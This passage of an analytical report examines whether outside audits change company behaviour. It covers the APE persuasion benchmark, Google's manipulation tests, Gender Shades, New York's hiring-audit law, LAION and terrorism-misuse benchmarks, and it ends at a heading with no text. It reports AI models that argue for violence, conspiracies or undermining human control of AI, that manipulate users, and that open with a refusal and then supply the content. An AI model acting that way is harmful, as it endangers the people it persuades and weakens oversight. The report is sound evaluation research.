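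That calculation shows that the two versions behaved differently, but not why. The evidence about the cause comes from only three versions of one model. The researchers contacted Google after an unusually bad version, and if the swings between Gemini versions have unrelated causes, the next version would usually look better whether or not anybody complained, an effect called regression to the mean. The rate had already changed between March and May, before the disclosure.

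Google also had little time to act on the disclosure before it released the June version. If the May results prompted the disclosure, Google had at most six weeks. A company can adjust a model's refusals in that time, particularly if it is already preparing a release, but Google would have had to reproduce the problem, train against it and check the result quickly. The August announcement says Google started work to solve the problem "for future models", which is an odd way to describe a fix released two months earlier. Google may also have changed the model or the filters around it between June and the test in August.

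### The retest of February 2026

Kowal and colleagues ran APE on three newer models and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the harmful statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried on nearly all of them, including those on mass murder and child sexual abuse. The same report lists a 35% attempt rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the models in the original study, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both old and small, had tried more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

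Gemini 3 Pro's result depended heavily on its reasoning level, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful statements at the low setting and about 25% at the high setting. This 65-point difference is larger than the drop that followed the disclosure, so comparing versions can mislead if their settings differ. A company that tested only at the high setting would miss most of the problem. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting.

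The wording of APE's instruction accounted for some of Gemini 3 Pro's persuasion attempts, but not most of them. When the researchers removed the instruction's mention of a research study and its appeal for maximum effort, the model still made attempts on 75% of the harmful statements. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas in the previous generation the Flash models had complied more often than Pro.

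The two near-zero results show that a company can sell a leading model that almost never complies with these requests, so the technical limits of the time do not explain Gemini 3 Pro's failure. That failure is also evidence that the disclosure had no lasting effect at Google. The retest does not report a new disclosure to Google or a reply from the company.

### Google's own manipulation tests

Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation before releasing it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model was better at manipulating people than material made without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. It did not reach Google's alert level for closer examination. Google judged the model acceptable to release because it had reached none of the company's capability thresholds, and also cited its general safety practices.

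In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) said that these tests were based on its experiments with human participants, which are the experiments on policy, finance and health by Akbulut and colleagues. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, when it was instructed to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. Talking to the model changed people's views on policy more than reading cards did, but instructing the model to manipulate made no significant further difference.

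These percentages measure manipulative style, while APE's measure whether a model tries to persuade. A calm, orderly argument for murder would count as an attempt in APE even though it contains none of the eight cues that Google counted. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have modest scores on manipulative style and still write almost any argument on request.

The results also varied by subject. On health, people who talked to the model when it had only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their existing belief than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers should study manipulation in the settings where people will use a model. By that reasoning, experiments on supplements and investment funds are a poor guide to recruitment for violence.

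Kowal and colleagues dispute Google's interpretation of its results. They point out that Google also found Gemini 3 Pro more prone to manipulate than its predecessors, and that the average odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5. Google found no significant difference because some of its error bars covered almost the whole chart. Kowal and colleagues think the new model is most likely both more willing to persuade and better at it. The averages point that way, but with errors that large they are equally weak evidence for an increase and for no change. If a company treats a non-significant rise as no rise, running a small study makes it easier to approve a release.

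More data might settle that disagreement without changing how Google's decision treats a model's willingness to persuade. Google DeepMind says its safety framework concentrates on the outcomes of manipulation, not the use of manipulative methods, because the framework is about capabilities. A model could therefore attempt persuasion on every harmful statement in APE without crossing the manipulation threshold. Google's content rules did forbid such output, but a rule against incitement doesn't by itself set the failure rate that should stop a release. A threshold based on success is hard to apply to the most harmful forms of persuasion, because researchers can measure a model's willingness to attempt them but cannot safely measure whether it succeeds.

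### Repeat tests and newer models

Other people have roughly reproduced the original APE paper's results. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version in a public library of tests for the British AI Security Institute's software, reports a run on 4 March 2026 with three models from spring 2025. Testing all three models on all 600 statements, with a single reply each, cost about $16 and took around 20 minutes per model. A company could afford that for every version it considers releasing, so the price of the test can't explain why a fault was missed.

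Begmuratov (2026) repeated part of the study in a training project run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Given 100 conspiracy statements, four open-weight models attempted persuasion on 85 to 100% of them. Begmuratov also found that safety training worked less well in small models when the conversation was in Uzbek. A near-zero rate of persuasion attempts in English may therefore not hold in languages with less training data. This matters because some extremist groups recruit in many languages.

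The February 2026 results appear to be the latest that APE's makers have published, and they don't cover the leading models of late 2026. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports nine other persuasion tests on fifteen models, including newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these tests concerned violence. The tasks ranged from persuading a simulated person to eat less meat to playing a con artist who asks for donations.

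The nine tests ranked the models very differently. Excluding one test that gave unreliable scores, the average correlation between tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The rankings differed partly because models refused some tasks and not others. They refused mostly manipulation tasks, and the more capable models were often the ones that refused.

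So some leading models in 2026 decline manipulative requests even when the stakes are low. But a model's behaviour on one persuasion task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Zaman and colleagues, cited by Dementaviciute and colleagues, found that the rankings of six models on manipulation barely correlated from one setting to the next. The near-zero scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are good evidence of how these models respond to APE's statements and instruction, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a recruitment request in another form.

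### Violence compared with conspiracy theories and control of AI

APE applies the same method to several harm domains, so it can help show whether companies take extreme harms more seriously. In the February retest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the harmful acts, but they refused only 15 to 20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Kowal and colleagues describe this refusal rate as an improvement from roughly zero.

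The difference existed before the companies learned their test results, so the comparison is not evidence about the effect of the tests. The table gives the share of statements on which three models from spring 2025 attempted persuasion, as measured by Inspect Evals.

| Model | Harmful acts | Undermining control of AI | Conspiracy theories | Controversial issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
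| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 93% | 79% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 20% | 13% | 61% |

GPT-4.1 already argued for every conspiracy theory and only a tenth of the harmful acts, so the difference between domains mostly reflects what companies had chosen to train against before APE existed. How much each domain changed afterwards is better evidence of how they responded to the test. In Anthropic's larger model, attempts to persuade people towards harmful acts fell from about 30% in Opus 4 to almost none in Opus 4.5, while refusals on conspiracies and control of AI rose by 15 to 20 points. These changes are similar in percentage points, but Anthropic removed nearly all of the remaining attempts on harmful acts and a fifth or less of those on conspiracies and control of AI. This would fit a company that wanted to eliminate extreme incitement and be only somewhat more cautious elsewhere, but the evidence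 comes from one pair of models that also differ in many other ways.

Not every earlier model had a refusal rate near zero. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini made no attempt to argue for most of the conspiracy and control statements. The later GPT-5.1 was much more willing to argue for them. OpenAI evidently could make a model that usually declined, but either chose not to keep that behaviour or didn't regard it as a goal. One possible reason, shown in the last column, is that o4-mini also failed to argue for nearly four in ten controversial positions, many of which students and debaters have good reason to explore.

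Severity alone doesn't explain this pattern. The APE paper treats the loss of human control over AI as a critical risk, yet the newer models refused to argue for undermining that control about as rarely as they refused to argue for conspiracy theories. The statements tested may be part of the reason. One of them asks the user to give the AI full access to a computer system, which could be dangerous, but administrators also do this for legitimate software. Urging a person to commit murder is a crime in many places, breaks every company's rules and has few legitimate uses. Any of those features could account for the near-zero rates, and APE has no category that separates them.

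### Whether the disclosure caused the improvement

FAR.AI's claim to have influenced OpenAI combines two pieces of work. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI tested GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and bypassed all of its real-time protections, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before release. This finding led directly to a fix, but the fix had nothing to do with models arguing for violence.

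On persuasion, OpenAI's record before the disclosure weakens the claim. The o4-mini version in the table dates from 16 April 2025, three weeks before the Gemini version whose results led the researchers to contact Google, and it never tried to persuade anyone towards the harmful acts. Claude Sonnet 4, which tried in 3% of cases, dates from 14 May. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each had a model that nearly always declined before a disclosure could have had much effect. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 later scored near zero in preliminary tests, the companies may have been applying the training that had worked in these earlier models. The disclosure could still have sped that up, particularly for Anthropic, whose most capable model had been arguing for almost a third of the harmful acts.

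In Google's case, the timing is stronger evidence that the disclosure had an effect, but the improvement was less durable. The disclosure plausibly contributed, but the swings between versions, the short interval and the failure of Gemini 3 Pro could also be explained by Google's general training moving the rate up and down, with nobody at the company keeping it steady.

The missing comparison with uninformed companies would take little work. The original study also tested models from Meta and Alibaba, which the researchers don't list among the companies they told. If newer Llama and Qwen models improved as much as the informed companies' models, the disclosure probably explains little. If they didn't improve, that would be stronger evidence that the disclosure had an effect. The comparison would be imperfect because the results were soon public and any company could read them.

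Because APE's statements and code are public, a developer could train a model to refuse APE's requests in particular. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but a future retest would be more convincing if it included statements the companies had never seen.

### What the figures say about terrorism

The paper and its announcement both open with the example of recruiting for ISIS, but terrorism is not one of APE's five harmful subcategories, so APE gives no rate for terrorism promotion. The closest figures are for mass murder and physical violence. Some statements in those subcategories describe acts that resemble terrorism, such as attacking strangers in crowds to spread fear, but the acts needn't involve a cause or an organisation.

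A test that included the missing elements could produce a higher or lower rate for terrorism than APE's general figures. The rate would be lower if companies have trained their models specifically to recognise the names of banned groups. It could be higher because propaganda often presents violence as defence, duty or belonging, and a model may be more willing to write that than to argue for killing strangers. The individual ISIS conversations show that Gemini models would sometimes produce recruitment appeals in 2025, but they don't show how often, or whether Google's changes reduced these appeals as much as they reduced arguments for other violence.

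Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, has tested terrorist misuse of AI models directly, but its benchmark mainly covers help with planning attacks. It uses requests that someone plotting an attack would make, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The leading models of 2025 already did well on this kind of request in APE's comparison. APE's published code lets anyone add categories, so a tester could measure terrorist recruitment on the same scale across successive models, for a few dollars per model.

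## Follow-up studies of audits outside terrorism

FAR.AI's retest had no uninformed companies for comparison, but an older study of face-analysis software included companies that the original test hadn't named. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what that original test, Gender Shades, had changed. Researchers call such a test an audit, which usually means an evaluation that outsiders run on a company's product to hold the company to account.

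### Face analysis before and after Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. The photographs showed members of parliaments, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

The researchers borrowed their method of disclosure from computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the maker before telling the public. On 19 December 2017, they sent the three companies the paper with no company named in it. The New York Times published the names on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the disclosure, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days. The retest in August 2018 used the same photographs to test all three services, and added Amazon and a small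 company called Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
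| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The empty cells limit what the comparison can show. A full estimate of the audit's effect on error rates would be

(N₂₀₁₈ − N₂₀₁₇) − (U₂₀₁₈ − U₂₀₁₇),

where N is the error rate of the named companies and U that of the unnamed ones. Nobody measured U₂₀₁₇. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 49% to the 31% found in 2018, Amazon would have matched IBM's improvement without any public criticism. The two unnamed companies also differed from the others in ways that could matter. Kairos was much smaller, and it had read Gender Shades and published a response to it.

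The audit probably caused much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The systems improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. Error rates for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, according to Raji and Buolamwini. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, although the original paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. This is a stronger case than the fall in Gemini's persuasion rate, because three companies improved, two of them acknowledged the test, and two companies the audit had not named still had error rates about as high as the named companies had a year earlier.

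IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own replication, compared with 16.97% in the retest. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. A company can accept an audit's findings, fix part of the problem and then choose a scoring rule that excludes most of the remaining errors.

The improvements may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task covered by the public audits, after which both companies had released updates. Amazon's update is further evidence that publicly naming companies works, since Amazon had not been named until the retest published its results. But the smaller gaps on the audited task also suggest that companies fix what auditors measure. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task,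 deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Gender Shades led companies to improve their systems over a harm much less serious than terrorism, and no law required them to respond. The fix took away little that customers valued, because overall accuracy rose along with fairness, whereas stricter refusals also block some legitimate requests. The paper also named three rivals at once, so each could lose business if only the others improved.

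Companies made a more expensive change in June 2020, when IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Campaigners had used the audit to argue for such limits. But the companies acted more than two years after Gender Shades, during mass protests over racial justice in the United States, so the protests probably explain the timing.

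### Compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City made audits compulsory instead of relying on publicity. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

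If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The law therefore doesn't require an employer with a bad ratio to change the tool, but the employer must publish the result, which a rejected applicant could use as evidence in court.

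Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

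These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other judgments. The employer decides whether that description fits, so two companies can use identical software and have different legal duties. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer violated the law or was exempt, and the study's title refers to this situation.

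Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but hiring tools in general may be less even-handed than this suggests. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. The maximum fine for failing to publish is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer with a bad result may risk less money by hiding it.

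Metaxa (2025) and co-authors later found 116 public audits between July 2023 and early November 2024. That is more than the students found, but the later search was not limited to a sample of employers, so the higher count doesn't show that compliance rose.

The city did little to find violators. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. The city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential ones in the same set. The auditors also phoned the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the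 tools.

*Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, says the agency had become more aggressive by November 2026. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use, but the agency actions it describes mostly concern prices and subscriptions. A new mayor had increased the agency's budget and staff, and a new commissioner had taken over, so the Comptroller's findings are at best one of several causes.

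Some employers did change their behaviour, but in response to the audit requirement itself. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants is unclear, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who took over.

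### Two kinds of material in the LAION datasets

The face-analysis and hiring audits both concerned bias, so they can't show whether more serious harms get a stronger response. Two audits of the same organisation, the German nonprofit LAION, come closer to showing this. LAION publishes very large lists of links to web images, with their captions, which developers use to train image generators.

*Multimodal datasets*, published by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe in October 2021, examined LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, and reported pornography, images of rape, racist slurs and degrading stereotypes. LAION left the dataset online. In March 2022 it released LAION-5B, which was more than ten times larger and included automatic scores for pornography and toxic content so that users could filter it themselves. The earlier dataset already had a simpler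 label for pornography, so the audit may have had little to do with these scores. In 2023 Birhane and other colleagues compared captions from the two releases and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the newer one. LAION again kept the datasets available.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION immediately took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M. It worked with child-protection groups to clean LAION-5B and published a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Copies that people had already downloaded stayed in circulation.

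The same maintainers responded to a report of hateful and pornographic material with labels, but withdrew the datasets after a report of child abuse material. Timing does not explain the difference well, since the second study of hateful content appeared in the same year as Thiel's report. The gravity of the harm probably mattered, but so did the law. Possessing or distributing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, while much of what the first audit found was lawful in many of them. LAION cited a zero-tolerance policy for illegal content when it took the datasets down.

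The second problem was also easier to fix. The suspected entries were about one in 1.8 million, so LAION could delete them and still have essentially the same dataset. Child-protection organisations already held lists of known images to check against. Nobody holds such a list for misogyny, and removing all of it would have required LAION to decide what counted and perhaps discard a substantial part of the data. An audit that found a few thousand identifiable images that were repellent but lawful would help to separate the effect of the law from that of the easier fix. If LAION had withdrawn the dataset for those images too, the law would matter less than it appears to.

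### Chatbots on voting and the news

Several tests in autumn 2026 examined how chatbots handled the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date on a third of these questions, Microsoft's Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth.

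Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, but gave no figures. Anthropic questioned the method because part of the test had used the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the public website and got similar results. Microsoft was the only company to report a specific change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published election policies in the months before the vote, but Microsoft had not.

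Anthropic had faced a similar test in early 2024, when a group of researchers and election officials judged more than half of the answers from five models to be inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) quotes the company as planning a new measure within weeks to give voters accurate information, because it did not retrain its model often enough to keep up with elections. The 2024 and 2026 tests used different questions and judges, so they can't show whether Claude's error rate fell, though it plainly remained high. Both tests also used the developers' interface, so they would miss a fix made only in the consumer app.

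Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, tested chatbots twice in 2026. In May, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Anthropic asked to see the data, and the other three companies did not comment. In the autumn, the error rate for eight models was almost 40%, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The two tests covered different sets of models, so the rise of about four points doesn't show that chatbots got worse, but a large improvement across the industry would probably have shown up in the results.

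One election test did have a quick retest. NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate. When AFP retested the tools, they cited fact-checkers instead. Google said it had addressed the issue because its systems quickly picked up the latest reporting, and Microsoft said little reliable information had existed when NewsGuard ran its test. Both explanations imply that the answers changed because better information had appeared online. If so, they would have improved without NewsGuard's test, and the tools could repeat the next false story just as easily.

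Chatbots' answers also vary from day to day, even when no story has prompted a change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but some answered a question correctly one day and incorrectly another. In mid-September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although he had left office in July. A researcher who asked a question once before a complaint and once after it could easily mistake this variation for a response to the complaint.

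The largest repeated test of news accuracy began at the BBC, which in February 2025 published the results of asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. Mondo's *AI nas uči pogrešno?* reports that 51% of the answers had significant problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then extended the test to 22 organisations in 18 countries, partly to see whether the assistants had improved. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists found significant problems in 45% of the answers in this second round.

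The six-point fall does not measure progress, because the second study covered many more broadcasters and languages, and the EBU warns against comparing the two totals directly. Comparing the BBC's results from the two rounds is fairer, and an EBU press release (2025) describes some improvement, with errors still common. That improvement may have had little to do with the BBC, since factual accuracy tends to rise with a model's general ability, and all four products were in the first study, so no company was left out to serve as a comparison. Google's Gemini did worst in the second round, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

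*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish repetition of the study in January 2026 had much the same results. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of news. Its broadcasters had already published the companies' error rates twice, and evidently did not think publicity was enough.

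These tests gave companies a less definite target than Gender Shades did. A face-analysis company could collect more photographs of darker-skinned women, retrain its model and expect the improvement to last. Election deadlines and prime ministers change, so a chatbot has to find the current answer each time, often from websites of uneven quality. Slow progress on news accuracy is therefore weak evidence that companies don't care about it.

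### What distinguishes the audits that worked

Birhane and colleagues found in their review that only some audits brought the accountability the auditors sought, which fits the cases above. The review is useful because individual cases are easy to select for their outcomes. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which summarises the review, notes that audits done outside universities often ended in significant sanctions or changes. Its example is a fine that Britain's data-protection regulator imposed on TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data.

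Regulators can demand internal records and impose penalties, while university researchers can usually only publish their findings. But regulators choose which companies to investigate, and investigations that end in a fine get more attention than those that don't. The known cases therefore probably make regulators' audits look more effective than they are. Gender Shades came from researchers with no legal power. It used a precise measure, named competing companies, set a deadline for replies and was followed by a second test. Most academic audits lack at least one of these features.

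According to *Can AI be Accountable?*, the review advises auditors to decide why they are assessing a system and what they want to happen as a result, as well as how to measure it. New York's law specified the calculation in detail but didn't specify what should happen after a bad ratio. The review also warns of audit-washing, in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so. An employer in New York can publish a favourable report but withhold an unfavourable one by deciding that the law doesn't cover its tool, so job seekers see no sign of a problem.

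## Outside tests of terrorist misuse and how companies responded

The companies in the Gender Shades audit had advance notice of the results and were later tested again. Terrorist misuse is a far graver harm, but companies have often had less notice of the results, and outsiders have rarely gone back to check a claimed fix. Most tests of terrorist misuse measure help with planning attacks, so there is less evidence about help with promoting terrorism.

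*Generating Terror*, which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published in 2024, reports one of the earliest of these tests. In the summer of 2023, the communication scholar Gabriel Weimann and five interns put more than 2,000 prompts to five chatbots. They got past the safeguards about half the time, according to The Jewish Press' *U of Haifa Study* (2024). That success rate is a poor measure of danger because it combines prompts such as a request for help raising money for Islamic State with prompts that could have an innocent purpose, such as a question about treating a gunshot wound without medical help. XGUARD, a 2025 benchmark of extremist content, is a better measure because it grades each response on a five-level scale of danger instead of marking it safe or unsafe.

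### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. According to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the testers put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, mainly asking for practical help. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent user could probably get more. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some a benign one such as research, and some no particular purpose. To judge uplift, the testers used equivalent automated web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded the difference between those results and the model's answer.

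By this measure, about a third of the responses gave uplift. Models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so a tester who read only the opening words would have counted those responses as safe. Roughly three in four of the 43% that weren't full refusals gave the user something a search would not.

Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from harm to research, although the technical content stayed the same. Tech Against Terrorism treats this as a weakness because anyone can claim to be a researcher. But unless a company can verify who its users are, it can narrow the gap only by refusing more real researchers or by helping more people who say they are terrorists.

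Models also refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Adam Hadley, the organisation's executive director, concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. This could also explain the gap between helping and persuading in APE, the persuasion test described earlier. If companies mostly protect against the harms they test for, adopting a new benchmark could widen that protection.

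The pilot is a weak guide to the products most people use. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, including two copies whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If they received as many prompts as the others and every compliant answer counted as uplift, excluding them would lower the overall share of responses that gave uplift from about 33% to about 28%. Each model also gave only about 90 responses, so its rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and small differences in the ranking mean little.

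The second edition, in October, was much larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation tested 162 models, ranked 134 of them and asked 627 questions. These were probably 209 requests, each asked three times with a different stated purpose, since ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes more than 200 requests in three rounds. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with graver subjects counting for more. Of the ranked models, 81 failed, 51 neither passed nor failed, and only two passed, both from Anthropic. Twenty-four models gave a complete answer to a user who had openly said they intended to commit terrorism.

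Failing a model for a single bad answer is a strict standard. If a model answers each dangerous question with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in n questions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If 200 of the questions concerned mass-casualty subjects (an invented figure), a model with a 99.5% chance of refusing each one would still fail about 63% of the time. Falcon3-7B, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, scored 99 out of 100 but was not one of the two models that passed. The strict rule suits the harm, because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs. But it also makes the share of failing models depend on how many questions the testers ask, and a company whose model scored 99 can reasonably say that the headline misrepresents it.

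In October, claiming to be a researcher raised the rate of answers nearly ninefold, to 16.9%. The equivalent rate in July was 42%, but the drop doesn't show that companies more than halved the problem in three months, because the test itself changed. The October edition ranked five times as many models, asked different questions, and replaced the requests that had no stated purpose with ones presented as a clandestine operation. To show whether the July results had changed anything, the organisation would need to ask the newest versions of the July models the same questions as in July.

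Companies had almost no time to respond to the second edition before it became news. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies on 8 October and invited comment. The next morning, The National reported the results in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026). According to ENTER.CO, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from WIRED, which had the report before publication. Meta told CBS News that its open-weight Llama 3.1 model undergoes safety evaluations and that its terms prohibit harmful use. Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but rejected some of its recommendations as incompatible with open research. Neither company announced a change to a model in its reply.

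Hadley hopes that customers will put pressure on developers. He told LBC that published results would let schools, parents and businesses pick the safer models, and that developers would then follow the demand. Competition for customers may have helped after Gender Shades, but that test measured something customers were paying for. A school may care which chatbot refuses to help a terrorist, but most customers will never ask for such help and so won't notice the difference.

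### Tests of radicalisation and extremist content

The Christchurch Call Foundation built its Elevate benchmark to cover an earlier stage, when a person's motivation to cause harm is still developing. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, told The Wayfinder that existing safety work on terrorism had focused on operational misuse, meaning attack planning, propaganda production and weapons. Her team wanted to know how chatbots affect someone exploring extremist ideas. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by the foundation's project partner Digital Public Square, describes using AI to simulate conversations, some of which involve glorifying terrorist attacks.

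Elevate tested 11 chatbots over several exchanges each. Paul Ash of the foundation explains in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* that much of the real harm happens in longer conversations, which tests using single questions would miss. Attempts to persuade became rarer in APE's longer conversations, but APE instructed the model to persuade, while in Elevate's scenarios the danger is that the user draws the model into agreement.

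Rice says one of her team's first hypotheses was that sycophancy would be part of the problem. If that is right, a company that made its chatbot less flattering for everyday reasons would also reduce a risk of terrorism, so a test for sycophancy could affect this more serious harm too. A good result is also harder to define in a test of radicalisation than in a test of attack planning. Refusing to discuss a grievance may only end the conversation, but a chatbot that continues has to challenge the user without endorsing violence. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) also tests chatbots across different phases of radicalisation and different ideologies.

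The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. In one task, researchers gave the model an article denying the Holocaust and asked for talking points to support it. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* reports that Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, and that all six models were weakest at identifying and countering extremist material. The ADL's Daniel Kelley thinks this is partly because companies focus on catastrophic harms, such as a user building a bomb or a chemical weapon.

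Tech Against Terrorism's October results fit Kelley's explanation. According to ENTER.CO, models that correctly refused questions about mass-casualty attacks failed on radicalisation. The radicalisation questions asked for advice on how to radicalise people, so they tested whether a model would help with recruitment, not whether it would write the appeals itself. The companies' own documents also make it hard to tell how much they test for either. The research network GNET (2026) found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 mention extremism as a subject of testing but don't define it.

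### Two undercover tests

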